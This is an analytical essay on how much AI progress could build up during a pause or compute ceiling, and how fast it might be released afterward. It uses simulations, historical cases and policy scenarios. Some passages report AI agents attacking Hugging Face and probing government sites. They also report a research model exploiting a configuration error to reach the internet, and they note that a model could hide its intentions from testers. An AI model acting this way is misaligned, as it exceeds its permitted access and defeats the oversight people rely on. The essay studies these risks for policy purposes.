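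A halt stops new chips from arriving, but developers can keep using the ones they have. Experimental compute grows 2x to 3x a year, so developers who halt in 2029 would have four to nine times as much as developers who halt in 2027. They would also have better algorithms and much less progress left to make.

The effect on algorithms is also gradual, because researchers lose only the chips they would have received later. The developer attributed about 70% of the growth in research effort to additional compute for experiments. Without it, the rate of algorithmic progress falls toward 30% of normal. In the 2027 run, algorithms improve at roughly half their normal rate on average over 12 years. Training compute has also stopped growing, so overall progress is about four times slower. In the 2029 run, the automated coder arrives before most of the slowdown occurs.

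The effect of a halt therefore depends on how close the milestone is when the halt begins. The simulation used estimates that have since changed. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August the medians within the group ranged from 2027 to 2030, according to Lifland and colleagues. If the true date is mid-2028, a halt at the start of 2027 would come only a year and a half earlier, and its effects would be more like those of the later halt in the simulation. Algorithms would then keep improving at close to their normal rate for most of a short ceiling, and the simple estimate would be closer to correct.

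### How much of the estimate survives

A narrow cap would forbid training stronger models but allow chip purchases, small experiments and sales to customers. If weaker revenue and investment reduced hardware growth from 3x to 2.5x a year and algorithmic growth from 6x to 5x, the two-year overhang would fall from 324x to 156x, which is 87% of the original when measured in orders of magnitude. These reductions in growth are guesses, but they show that the commenter's figure of 90% is plausible.

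A broad cap would limit research as well. For example, Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies could be required to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. For a company that now uses half of its compute for research, 5% would be a tenfold cut. In the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut in experimental compute makes algorithmic progress about 2.5 times slower. Over two years at that pace, algorithms would improve by 4.2x instead of 36x. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because some of the published safety research would also improve capabilities.

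| Two-year capability ceiling | Chips | Algorithms | Overhang | Share of simple estimate, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple estimate | 9x | 36x | 324x | 100% |
| Narrow cap | 6.25x | 25x | 156x | 87% |
| Broad cap, chip spending keeps rising | 9x | 4.2x | 38x | 63% |
| Broad cap, chip spending stays flat | 3x | 4.2x | 13x | 44% |
| No algorithmic progress, chip spending stays flat | 3x | 1x | 3x | 19% |

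Under a cap on training compute alone, the overhang would be closer to the figures for chips.

The scenario in the last row is hard to achieve. Even if companies had to use all of their compute to serve customers, Lifland and colleagues expect that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, and a quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed almost no computation to test. Chips would also keep accumulating as long as customers paid to use existing models. Removing that part of the overhang would require a limit on making or buying chips. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* preferred such a limit, reasoning that if a big new chip factory opens five years late, the chip industry cannot make up the lost time as easily as software developers can.

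## How quickly could stored progress be turned into capability?

After a two-year ceiling, developers might have a few hundred times more effective compute than the ceiling had allowed them to use, but they would still have to build a model that used it. How abruptly AI improved would depend on how long that took.

### Catching up or starting again

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Impacts essay on overhang describes two possibilities for what happens after a limit ends. In the first, which can be called the catch-up model, a developer quickly returns to the path it would have followed without the limit. In the second, which can be called the resume model, it restarts at its old speed.

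The essay illustrates these models with a graph of either capability or the size of the largest training run over time. A red line shows progress with no pause, and three others show what might happen after a pause. The purple line climbs almost back to the red one, the green line stays behind because progress only resumes at its old pace, and the blue line ends up in between. Which model is right also matters to a leading company considering its own pause. If it can catch up afterward, it keeps most of its lead over rivals, but if it can only resume its old pace, its lead shrinks by the length of the pause.

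Stein-Perlman suggested asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the same amount of compute in 2018. Similarly, how much weaker would a model trained with 10²⁸ operations be if a developer trained it now instead of in a few years? If the earlier model would be nearly as good, compute is most of what matters, and a developer that suddenly gets more compute should catch up.

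The early model would probably be much weaker, but this only partly supports the resume model. A developer that trained its model three years early would lack three years of algorithmic progress, which at 6x a year is worth 216 times as much training compute. Under a ceiling, however, researchers would still find many of the same algorithms, but they would lack the experience of training the models in between. Stein-Perlman expected a run of 10²⁸ operations to go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, but he did not know how much better.

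If a limit applied only to releasing models, developers could keep training stronger ones privately and learning from each. The public might then see several years of progress on the day the limit ended.

### What slows the first large training run

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Larger projects take longer because they depend on more construction.

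| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

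These times can shrink. xAI built its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI thought the extra lead time for each factor of ten might be as short as four months.

The whole two-year overhang of 324x could be released in less than the two and a half years that a year per factor of ten would imply. Better algorithms need no construction, and the hardware part of the overhang consists of chips that developers have already installed and are using for something else. Epoch AI says that lead times mainly limit a developer's total stock of compute. It expected that developers could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. A developer that divided its research compute as OpenAI did in 2024 could put ten times as much into final training runs just by suspending its experiments.

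Lead times would slow the buildup of chips during a ceiling more than their use afterward. They would still matter after the ceiling if developers had cancelled orders and had to start building again. Installed chips might also be hard to switch to training, since a company might have spread them across many sites or promised their output to customers. It could probably switch some at once and the rest over several months.

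The training run itself also takes time, about three months for a new leading model according to Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025). Post-training is much faster, so developers could add some stored improvements to their existing models within weeks.

A training run on far more chips than before may also go wrong. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work on the AuroraGPT language models, warns that "at scale, failure is the default". Its remedy is to prepare for recovery at three levels, restarting a process, a machine or the whole job depending on the fault. Developers usually meet such problems gradually as their runs grow, but after a ceiling they would meet several years' worth at once.

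A cautious developer might scale up in steps rather than start with the largest run it could afford. Epoch AI points out that smaller steps show how well an algorithm works with more compute before anyone commits to a much larger run. Two or three steps of three months each would spread the release of stored progress over six to nine months. But a developer that knew when the ceiling would end could move faster by preparing the data, software and chips beforehand. If gw's explanation of OpenAI's recent pretraining progress is right, OpenAI has already used up about two years of backlog in a few months.

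### More chips can run more AI researchers

Once AI can do AI research, a developer can use its chips to run copies of a model that look for better algorithms as soon as the model is trained. The longer the ceiling lasted, the more chips the developer would have for running those copies.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* works out how stored progress might make a pause backfire. It estimates how fast capability would rise at "takeoff", the moment when AI can do more than about 90% of cognitive work and progress becomes explosive.

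The model measures capability in orders of magnitude and adds up three contributions:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency).

Each contribution comes from a fixed pool of possible improvement. The investment pool, for example, holds four orders of magnitude. The post calls these pools overhangs, although no limit created them. Before takeoff, developers use about 3.7% of what remains in each pool every year. Takeoff starts when the three contributions add up to 36 orders of magnitude.

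After that, AI does the research and the pools drain much faster. The speed of takeoff is the sum, over the three pools, of

initial size × share remaining × rate of use.

New hardware and new investment are relatively slow to turn into capability because both require building things first. Software has the most stored progress and the shortest delays, so it contributes most to how quickly capability could rise.

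Takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, so developers who reach it with less progress in one area must have made more in another. If a pause holds back software while spending continues, developers reach that level with bigger computers and cruder algorithms. Much of the possible software progress is then still to come when AI becomes able to make it quickly.

Bigger computers can also run more AI researchers. This estimate assumes that with 100 times the investment, a developer trains a model ten times larger on ten times as much data. When training ends, the same computer can run ten times as many copies of the model as before. Because the copies think alike and duplicate some of each other's work, the estimate uses the square root of their number, so research output rises by a factor of about 3.2. In general, the rate at which AI uses up the software pool rises with the fourth root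 of investment.

The author then assumed that developers would use up the investment pool three times faster before takeoff. This raised peak speed from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year without the effect of extra copies, and from 24 to 52 with it. The author did not model a software pause separately, but argued that it would have a similar effect because it too would leave more of the software pool unused.

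These speeds are not forecasts. The author set some of the parameters arbitrarily, chose others so that takeoff would start around 2040, and warned that the post, which took 33 hours, could be wrong in important ways. Even the relative increase depends on those choices. The author also raised the concern that AI systems might spend much more computing power on each problem, so a developer could run fewer of them at once. That concern now looks serious, because current models do use much more computing power per problem when they reason at length or act as agents.

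Tom Davidson commented that the post's model underestimates the benefits of raising spending quickly. The model keeps the investment pool at a fixed size, whereas he thought the pool was doubling every couple of years as the world spent more on AI chips. Training larger AI models sooner would leave the pool less time to grow. His comment weakens the post's case against early investment. It also strengthens the worry about ceilings, because a ceiling gives the pool more time to grow.

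The model best fits the broad cap described earlier, which after two years leaves companies with nine times the chips but only 4.2 times more efficient algorithms. Under the post's square-root rules, ninefold investment gives three times as many copies, which in turn give 1.7 times the research output. That is a real increase, but much smaller than the jump from 24 to 52 might suggest. Another commenter observed that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody is controlling it, and that a pause might help people gain that control.

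### Would the researchers run out of experiments?

A million AI researchers might have plenty of ideas and too few chips to test them. To put this objection in precise terms, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard formula from economics:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here *Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is compute, *L* is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and the weight α is set at one half. ρ describes how easily thinking can replace compute. If ρ is negative, more thinking helps less and less, and with *K* fixed at 1, the speed can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ), however many researchers there are.

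An estimate from US manufacturing puts ρ at about −0.4, which would limit software progress to about six times its current speed. Researchers at Epoch AI used this estimate to argue that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would soon end. Other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit progress to between about 2 and 100 times its current speed.

Forethought's analysis gives reasons to doubt that these figures apply to AI. They come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers rather than making workers smarter. Better algorithms also mean that experiments need less compute, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. And over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so developers could run fewer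 experiments close to the largest scale, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. The analysis gives a best guess for ρ of between −0.2 and 0, which allows at least a 32-fold speed-up. It also gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise by five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

The past decade is good evidence that researchers can learn from relatively small experiments. But total compute grew throughout that decade, so it cannot show what would happen if compute stood still. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that thinking could replace compute quite easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in a version that assumed progress needs experiments near the largest scale.

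However, a developer that passes a given level of capability after a two-year ceiling has nine times the chips it would have had if it had passed that level at the start. In Forethought's formula, the maximum speed of research is proportional to compute (*K*). With ρ at −0.4, the developer's maximum speed is therefore about 51 times the speed at the start of the ceiling, rather than six times. A shortage of compute that would have prevented an intelligence explosion before the ceiling might no longer prevent one afterward.

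The gain would be smaller if some research still needed people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many tasks that all have to be done, some of which only humans can do. More copies of the same AI still could not do those tasks. A more capable AI could take over some of them, but developers would have to train it first.

New algorithms may also need larger training runs before they help much. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability *C* depends on algorithms *A* and training compute *T* as follows:

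*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

If algorithms have advanced further than compute during a ceiling, improving them more does nothing until *T* rises. Raising *T* ninefold then raises *C* by a factor of 81. The developer gets a large jump from its first big run. By then it has used up its spare chips, so its chip supply limits how fast it can go and Epoch AI's lead times apply in full.

### How much of the research AI does already

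METR looked for this kind of acceleration inside Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

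METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone has made progress at Anthropic about 70% faster. The other Forethought analysis collected speculative estimates that fully automating software research would at first make it 2 to 20 times faster. Anthropic may already be close to the bottom of that range, even though people still do part of the work.

Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly during the period, so the finding does not show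 that AI researchers could manage without new chips. It is more relevant to the end of a ceiling, when researchers would have new chips.

Other evidence is less dramatic. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated that recent gains were only 9% per point, though they thought the figure was rising. They also describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Returns fell much more slowly for human researchers.

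AI might therefore use up the easy ideas in a stock very quickly and then slow down, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. It could also help much more with some parts of training than with others. For example, if the software that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, even a perfect AI engineer can only double its speed.

### The same overhang over three months and three years

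Suppose that a two-year capability ceiling has stored 324x, that developers eventually recover all of it, and that ordinary progress of 18x a year continues in the meantime. If the ceiling lasted *T* years and the release takes *R* years, progress during the release is

1 + *T*/*R*

times as fast as usual. Releasing two years of progress over three months makes AI advance nine times as fast as usual. Releasing it over three years makes AI advance 1.67 times as fast, a smaller acceleration than METR's main estimate for Anthropic over the past year.

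The table shows effective compute as a multiple of the level at the ceiling.

| Time after the ceiling ends | Released over 3 months | Released over 3 years | Resume model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 670x | 3.3x | 2.1x |
| 1 year | 5,800x | 120x | 18x |
| 2 years | 105,000x | 15,000x | 324x |
| 3 years | 1.9 million x | 1.9 million x | 5,800x |

In the three-month case, the developer has prepared and moves its chips to a single training run as soon as the ceiling ends. Its next model has 670 times the effective compute of its last one, and nobody has studied any model in between. In the three-year case, the developer frees its chips gradually and trains a new model every three months. Each has 3.3 times the effective compute of the one before, compared with 2.1 times in ordinary progress. Safety researchers can examine twelve models over the three years.

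If the ceiling applied only to training compute, only the ninefold growth in chips would be left to release. In the fast case, the first model after three months would then have about 19 times the effective compute of the model before it, instead of 670 times.

The table leaves out any speedup from models helping with AI research after the ceiling ends. In the fast case, the new model could start work on its successor in the fourth month, with nine times as many chips as developers had when the ceiling began. In the slow case, each new model could help shorten the remaining wait, so a release initially on course to take three years might finish sooner.

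If companies keep their chips busy during a short ceiling and know when it will end, the release is likely to be closer to three months than to three years. Debugging and commitments to customers could plausibly stretch it to between six months and a year, but progress would still be three to five times as fast as usual. A three-year release is more likely if developers stop buying chips during the ceiling, or if the government raises the limit in steps instead of removing it.

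## Has any technology jumped when a limit on it ended?

Governments have banned or capped technologies before, and wars have interrupted others, so the models can be checked against history. In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched for technologies that had jumped after an outside restraint ended. He concluded there were no good examples. The closest was the land speed record for cars, which rose very quickly for two years in the 1960s and then stalled again.

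### A search through several hundred graphs

Heninger looked for technologies that had paused while an important input, such as the engines in cars, kept improving. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a law or a war. Technologies that stall because engineers run out of ideas, then take off when someone finds a new one, are poor evidence about what happens when a government lifts a ban.

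He used 21 case studies from AI Impacts' earlier work on sudden technological jumps and the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of them tracking cost and production. He looked through several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a flat stretch, then a fast climb back to the trend. He also tried to think of technologies that a government had banned and later made fully legal.

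The land speed record came closest to jumping when a limit ended. John Cobb drove at about 369 miles an hour in August 1939, just before the war moved engineers and factories to other work. He raised his record to 394 in 1947, and then nobody made significant progress for 16 years. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. Craig Breedlove took the record to 407 in a jet-powered car in 1963, and by November 1965 he had passed 600.

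The land speed record is quite a good match for a hardware overhang, since better engines existed for years before anyone could put one in a car. But the record never quite returned to the trend Heninger fitted to 1920–1940, and another long pause followed. He also noted that very few people were trying. Even the most expensive record-breaking cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. If more had been at stake, someone might have obtained a jet engine sooner, and the record might have risen more smoothly.

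Optical fiber came much closer to the expected shape. Growth in its capacity paused, then sped up until capacity returned to the old trend, where it stayed for more than a decade. However, the cause came from the technology itself. A new generation of cables had usually needed one big design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators advanced in similar bursts as physicists exhausted one design and moved to the next.

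The United States banned alcohol during Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, while manufacturing in general became more efficient and other countries kept brewing and distilling. If American producers had benefited from all that progress as soon as the ban ended, alcohol should have become much cheaper in 1933. Heninger could not find a usable price series, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that prices collapsed. The Great Depression would also have reduced drinking, so this is weak evidence either way.

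Heninger expected AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if the ban ended at all, but he still thought an overhang was plausible enough to worry about. One commenter found his "no" too strong and would have preferred him to say that one case barely matched and the others did not. Another made the more important point that a technology can jump without returning to its old trend. By that looser standard, the land speed record counts as a positive case, and a search for full recoveries could have missed others like it.

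### Bans that never fully end

Heninger attributed the lack of examples mainly to politics. The coalition that won a temporary ban is usually still there when the ban comes up for renewal, and the industry that opposes it has less money than before. He cited a study of closely decided state referendums, which found that about 40% of the resulting policies were still in force a century later.

When a ban does end, the rules that follow are often stricter than those before it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar in 1975, scientists could resume most of the work, but only under strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of these, but the rules are still tighter than before the halt.

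A ban can also drive money and talent out of a field. Heninger used nuclear power as an example of a field that few people expect to recover fully from such damage. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety regulation reversed the trend. If the old trend had continued to 2023, a reactor would be about a million times cheaper than one today, but people who want to relax the rules hope for a tenfold drop in cost.

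The million-fold figure is a slightly unfair test of the overhang argument, because a reactor can't cost less than its concrete and steel. One commenter did see nuclear power as a case of overhang, since engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. If the rules were relaxed, the commenter expected growth to be slow at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, and faster later.

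These political reasons make it less likely that anyone would lift an AI ceiling suddenly, but we can infer much less from them about what would happen if someone did.

### Most technologies wait for their own research

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog gave a better reason to doubt that the survey applies to AI. Progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, so if that research stops, no unused progress builds up. AI progress may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses work on the most advanced models.

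The survey's cases fit this distinction fairly well. Progress in optical fiber depended on improving the fiber itself. Racing cars needed better engines, which air forces and airlines were paying to develop, and record attempts made up essentially none of the market for them. So the one case with a burst after an outside pause is also the one in which the input improved for unrelated reasons. One case is very little evidence, but it means that the hundreds of graphs without a burst are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

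AI is somewhere between nuclear power and the land speed record. A broad, long ban would look more like nuclear power because it would reduce demand for chips. A narrow cap on the largest training runs would look more like the land speed record because it would leave most of that demand in place.

### Battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which another commenter suggested, is probably the best historical comparison. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Great powers have rarely capped a technology so important to their security, let alone dropped the cap afterward.

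The treaty stopped nearly all construction of new battleships for ten years, and a second treaty extended the stop until 1936. New battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also capped each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers had separate caps, including 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan.

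The treaty put no limit on aircraft, and they improved greatly. Designers replaced biplanes with cleaner monoplanes and fitted much more powerful engines. Navies learned to launch and land planes at sea and to attack with dive bombers and torpedoes. The US Navy's first carrier, a converted coal ship, entered service in 1922. In 1929 the navy used the much larger *Saratoga* for a mock surprise attack on the Panama Canal.

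Navies used much of this progress by flying the new planes from the carriers the treaty allowed. Their fleets became more capable within the limit, and the treaty mainly held back the number and size of the ships. This resembles how better algorithms can make AI models more capable under a cap on training compute.

Japan began building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, less than a year after the limits expired, from designs it had been working on since 1934. At about 65,000 tons, the ship was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed, and it had 18-inch guns. British and Japanese designers had already planned ships with 18-inch guns in 1921, before the treaty ended those plans, so in gun size, at least, *Yamato* was a return to earlier plans rather than a jump. It also took four years to build, whereas the spare chips left by an AI ceiling would already be running.

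The commenter was more interested in what the United States built, which by this count was only ten new battleships but 141 aircraft carriers. Most were small escort carriers, each of which the commenter counted as 30% of a fleet carrier. On that basis, the country had the equivalent of 7.3 fleet carriers at the start of the war and built another 61.2, or 8.4 times as many. The commenter thought the speed of the buildup was a strategic surprise that doomed Japan's war plans.

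Heninger looked into the case and discussed it with Bean, who writes the naval history blog *Naval Gazing*. He found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. In these figures, there seemed to be an overhang for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. American tonnage rose 5.8-fold between 1940 and 1945.

Bean convinced Heninger not to trust the figures. The figures mixed warships with supply ships, and ships in active service with ships in reserve. They gave the wrong years for the last battleship's retirement and the first nuclear submarine, and some seemed to be off by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that no data set for the period was accurate to within a factor of two.

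He also doubted that better data would settle much, because an industrial country's tonnage depends mostly on how much it chooses to spend, which depends on the international situation. Bean agreed that the war explained the carriers, and thought that without either the treaties or the war, the US Navy would not have had more than 30 fleet carriers in 1945.

The dates support the view that the speed of the American carrier buildup had more to do with the war than with the end of the treaty limits. The limits ended in December 1936, but Congress did not approve its enormous naval expansion until July 1940, a month after France fell. If unused potential had been enough to cause a burst, it should have come sooner. But planes had improved during the treaty years, so once the United States had a reason to build carriers quickly, it could fill them with aircraft far better than those of 1922.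 The case therefore shows that a capped technology can return in a much more powerful form.

### A chess champion on a 1994 computer

Experiments with old computers measure unused potential more cleanly. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with hundreds of special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) and a 2021 follow-up, the LessWrong user hippke estimated how small a computer could have beaten Kasparov with modern software.

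The test limited the computation available to Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016. Its rating was still around 3,000 with about as much computation as an ordinary 1997 PC could provide, while Kasparov's never went much above 2,850. Stockfish fell to his level only at the speed of a 100-megahertz 486, a processor on sale in 1994. hippke estimated the hardware overhang in chess at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

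That is roughly the size of the 324x overhang estimated for a two-year AI ceiling, but it took programmers about two decades to find the better methods. This was an overhang in the older, accidental sense, because in 1994 programmers were free to write a stronger program but did not know how. They used each improvement soon after finding it, and chess programs got better gradually. The 486 did not suddenly reach world-champion strength, because most owners had thrown theirs away by the time the software existed.

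Running a good method can take much less compute than discovering it. A 1994 computer could have run Stockfish, but Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having volunteers' computers play thousands of games, which would have taken far too long on the PCs of the time. If an AI ceiling also restricted researchers' experiments, they might miss some algorithms for this reason.

The result may not carry over fully to current AI, either. hippke found that chess programs that use neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than classical programs do. A chess program can also play as soon as someone installs it, without a long training run.

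### OpenAI's training halts in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its own training twice in 2026, which is the nearest thing to a direct test. It described the first halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

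The second halt came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reports differ on how long the halt lasted. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) put it at 11 days, which would mean it began around 20 September. The Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dated the decision to 25 September, six days before training resumed.

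OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, during the second halt. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay postponed public access to a model OpenAI already had, so it is not evidence about how quickly training recovers.

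The launch of GPT-6 Astra is not an example of such a jump either. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), Astra was out by 11 September. That was within weeks of the first halt, but OpenAI had already been testing Astra models in early August. Sam Altman said at the time that he still expected new models soon and that the hold would affect later releases (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*).

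There is too little evidence to tell whether OpenAI caught up, and the halts were probably too short for any catch-up to be visible. At the recent rate of 18x a year, two weeks of unused progress would multiply effective compute by about 1.12. That is roughly 0.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising about 17 points a year. Even if both halts had stopped all progress, for 25 days in total, the loss would have been about 1.2 points. Ordinary differences between one model and the next could easily hide a recovery that small. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next pretraining run, which would amount to only about two points.

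OpenAI's experience does fit one of Heninger's observations, because training restarted under tighter rules. The company barred internet access and now requires much more monitoring of its strongest models. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computation it monitors. These measures would slow its work slightly even after a halt ended.

The large reinforcement learning run would be a better test, because OpenAI held it back for longer than two weeks, while its researchers could keep improving the methods it would use. If the resulting model were as strong as the one OpenAI would have had by that date without the delay, that would be evidence for the catch-up model. Outsiders could judge this only if OpenAI published what it had originally expected from the run, and when.

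## What happens if a ceiling breaks instead of being lifted?

OpenAI chose when to restart its training in 2026, and it tightened its safeguards first. But a ceiling set by law or treaty might end at an unplanned time. AI Impacts pointed out that the overhang does not affect how fast AI improves until the ceiling ends.

### How a ceiling can end

The AI Impacts essay lists several ways a ceiling on training compute could end suddenly. The law might expire without anyone renewing it, or it might include a condition that ends the limit when met. The government might repeal it because attitudes to AI have changed or a rival country's progress has caused a "Sputnik moment". A court might find it illegal, or developers might evade it. These endings differ in how much warning they give and in who can use the overhang first.

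| How the ceiling ends | Warning | Who can use the overhang first |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches its expiry date | Possibly years | Every developer, after preparing |
| A set condition comes true | Depends on the condition | Every developer |
| The government repeals it | Probably months | Every developer it covered |
| A court strikes it down | People know a ruling is coming, but not the result | Every developer in that country |
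| A rival's progress alarms the government | Little | The rival, then everyone else |
| A developer evades it | None | The evader alone |

An expiry date gives governments the most time to prepare, but developers can prepare too. Someone who evades the ceiling probably has far fewer chips than the whole industry and so can use only part of the overhang, but nobody else knows that anything has changed.

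A low cap is easier to evade. According to the essay, governments could monitor training runs above 10²⁶ operations much more easily than all those above 10²⁰. Any fixed cap also gets harder to enforce as the world's computing power grows, although monitoring may improve too. If only one country has a cap, foreign developers may keep going until their progress frightens that country's government into repealing it. The essay's advice to anyone proposing a ceiling is to think about when it will end and what will come after it.

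### Why a government might keep postponing the end

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that the overhang could itself keep a pause in place. If officials expect AI capabilities to jump when they lift the limit, they may hesitate to lift it. The overhang grows while they wait, which gives them more reason to hesitate. At recent rates, each year of delay would make the jump 18 times larger.

Barnett put the chance of an open-ended restriction that delays advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%. Temporary limits sometimes become permanent. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every reactor. An AI pause might be especially hard to end if governments demanded proof of safety, because a model could hide its intentions from the people testing it.

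This loop would not necessarily lead to a jump. A government that never lifts the ceiling never releases the overhang, and Barnett thought that officials might also end a pause very slowly. But with every postponement, the overhang grows and courts, rivals and evaders have another year in which to end the ceiling themselves. His argument therefore implies that governments are less likely to lift a ceiling suddenly, but that an uncontrolled break would be more dangerous.

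Barnett also doubted that a pause could last for decades without a worldwide police state. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made hardware about ten times more expensive, ordinary progress could bring the price back down within a decade.

### Better algorithms help a secret project

Algorithmic progress causes a similar problem, usually faster. Each improvement reduces the compute that a secret project needs. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), warns that models that now require a city-sized data center to train might one day need only the hardware of a university laboratory. At that point, countries that don't trust each other could no longer check that everyone was obeying a limit, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

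Suppose that training a dangerous model takes a tenth of the world's computing power for three months, and that a secret project has 0.5% of the total. The project has one-twentieth of the chips it needs, so with today's algorithms its training run would take five years. If algorithms improve 6x a year and the project learns of the improvements, it could wait about 20 months and then train the model in three months. If governments slow algorithmic progress to 1.5x a year, the wait would be more than seven years.

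A ceiling that stops the largest training runs but doesn't restrict research gets easier to evade every year. A government could restrict research too, but it would then have to decide whether AI should progress at all during the limit and, if so, where that progress should come from.

### Plan A slows software and keeps building chips

The most detailed answer is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its announcement, the group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

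The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. They then move nearly all of these chips to data centers that both sides can inspect. Companies must publish their algorithms, and a consortium of governments decides which are too dangerous to use. Models keep improving until the mid-2030s under a ceiling that both countries raise together. The governments then hold AI at about the level of the most talented humans while very large numbers of AI systems work on making superintelligence safe.

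From about 2030, most of the progress comes from chips. The world's stock of computing power grows about 5x a year at first and about 1.3x to 2x a year from 2034. It is about 100 times larger by the start of 2033 and about 10,000 times larger by 2040.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares building up chips under a ceiling to a city halting a fire outside its gates and then building huge wooden structures to study it. If the deal breaks down, someone could switch those chips to AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, a breakdown in 2033, after two tenfold increases, would make the explosion about 25 times faster, and one in 2040, after four, would make it about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two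 weeks in the first case and a day or less in the second.

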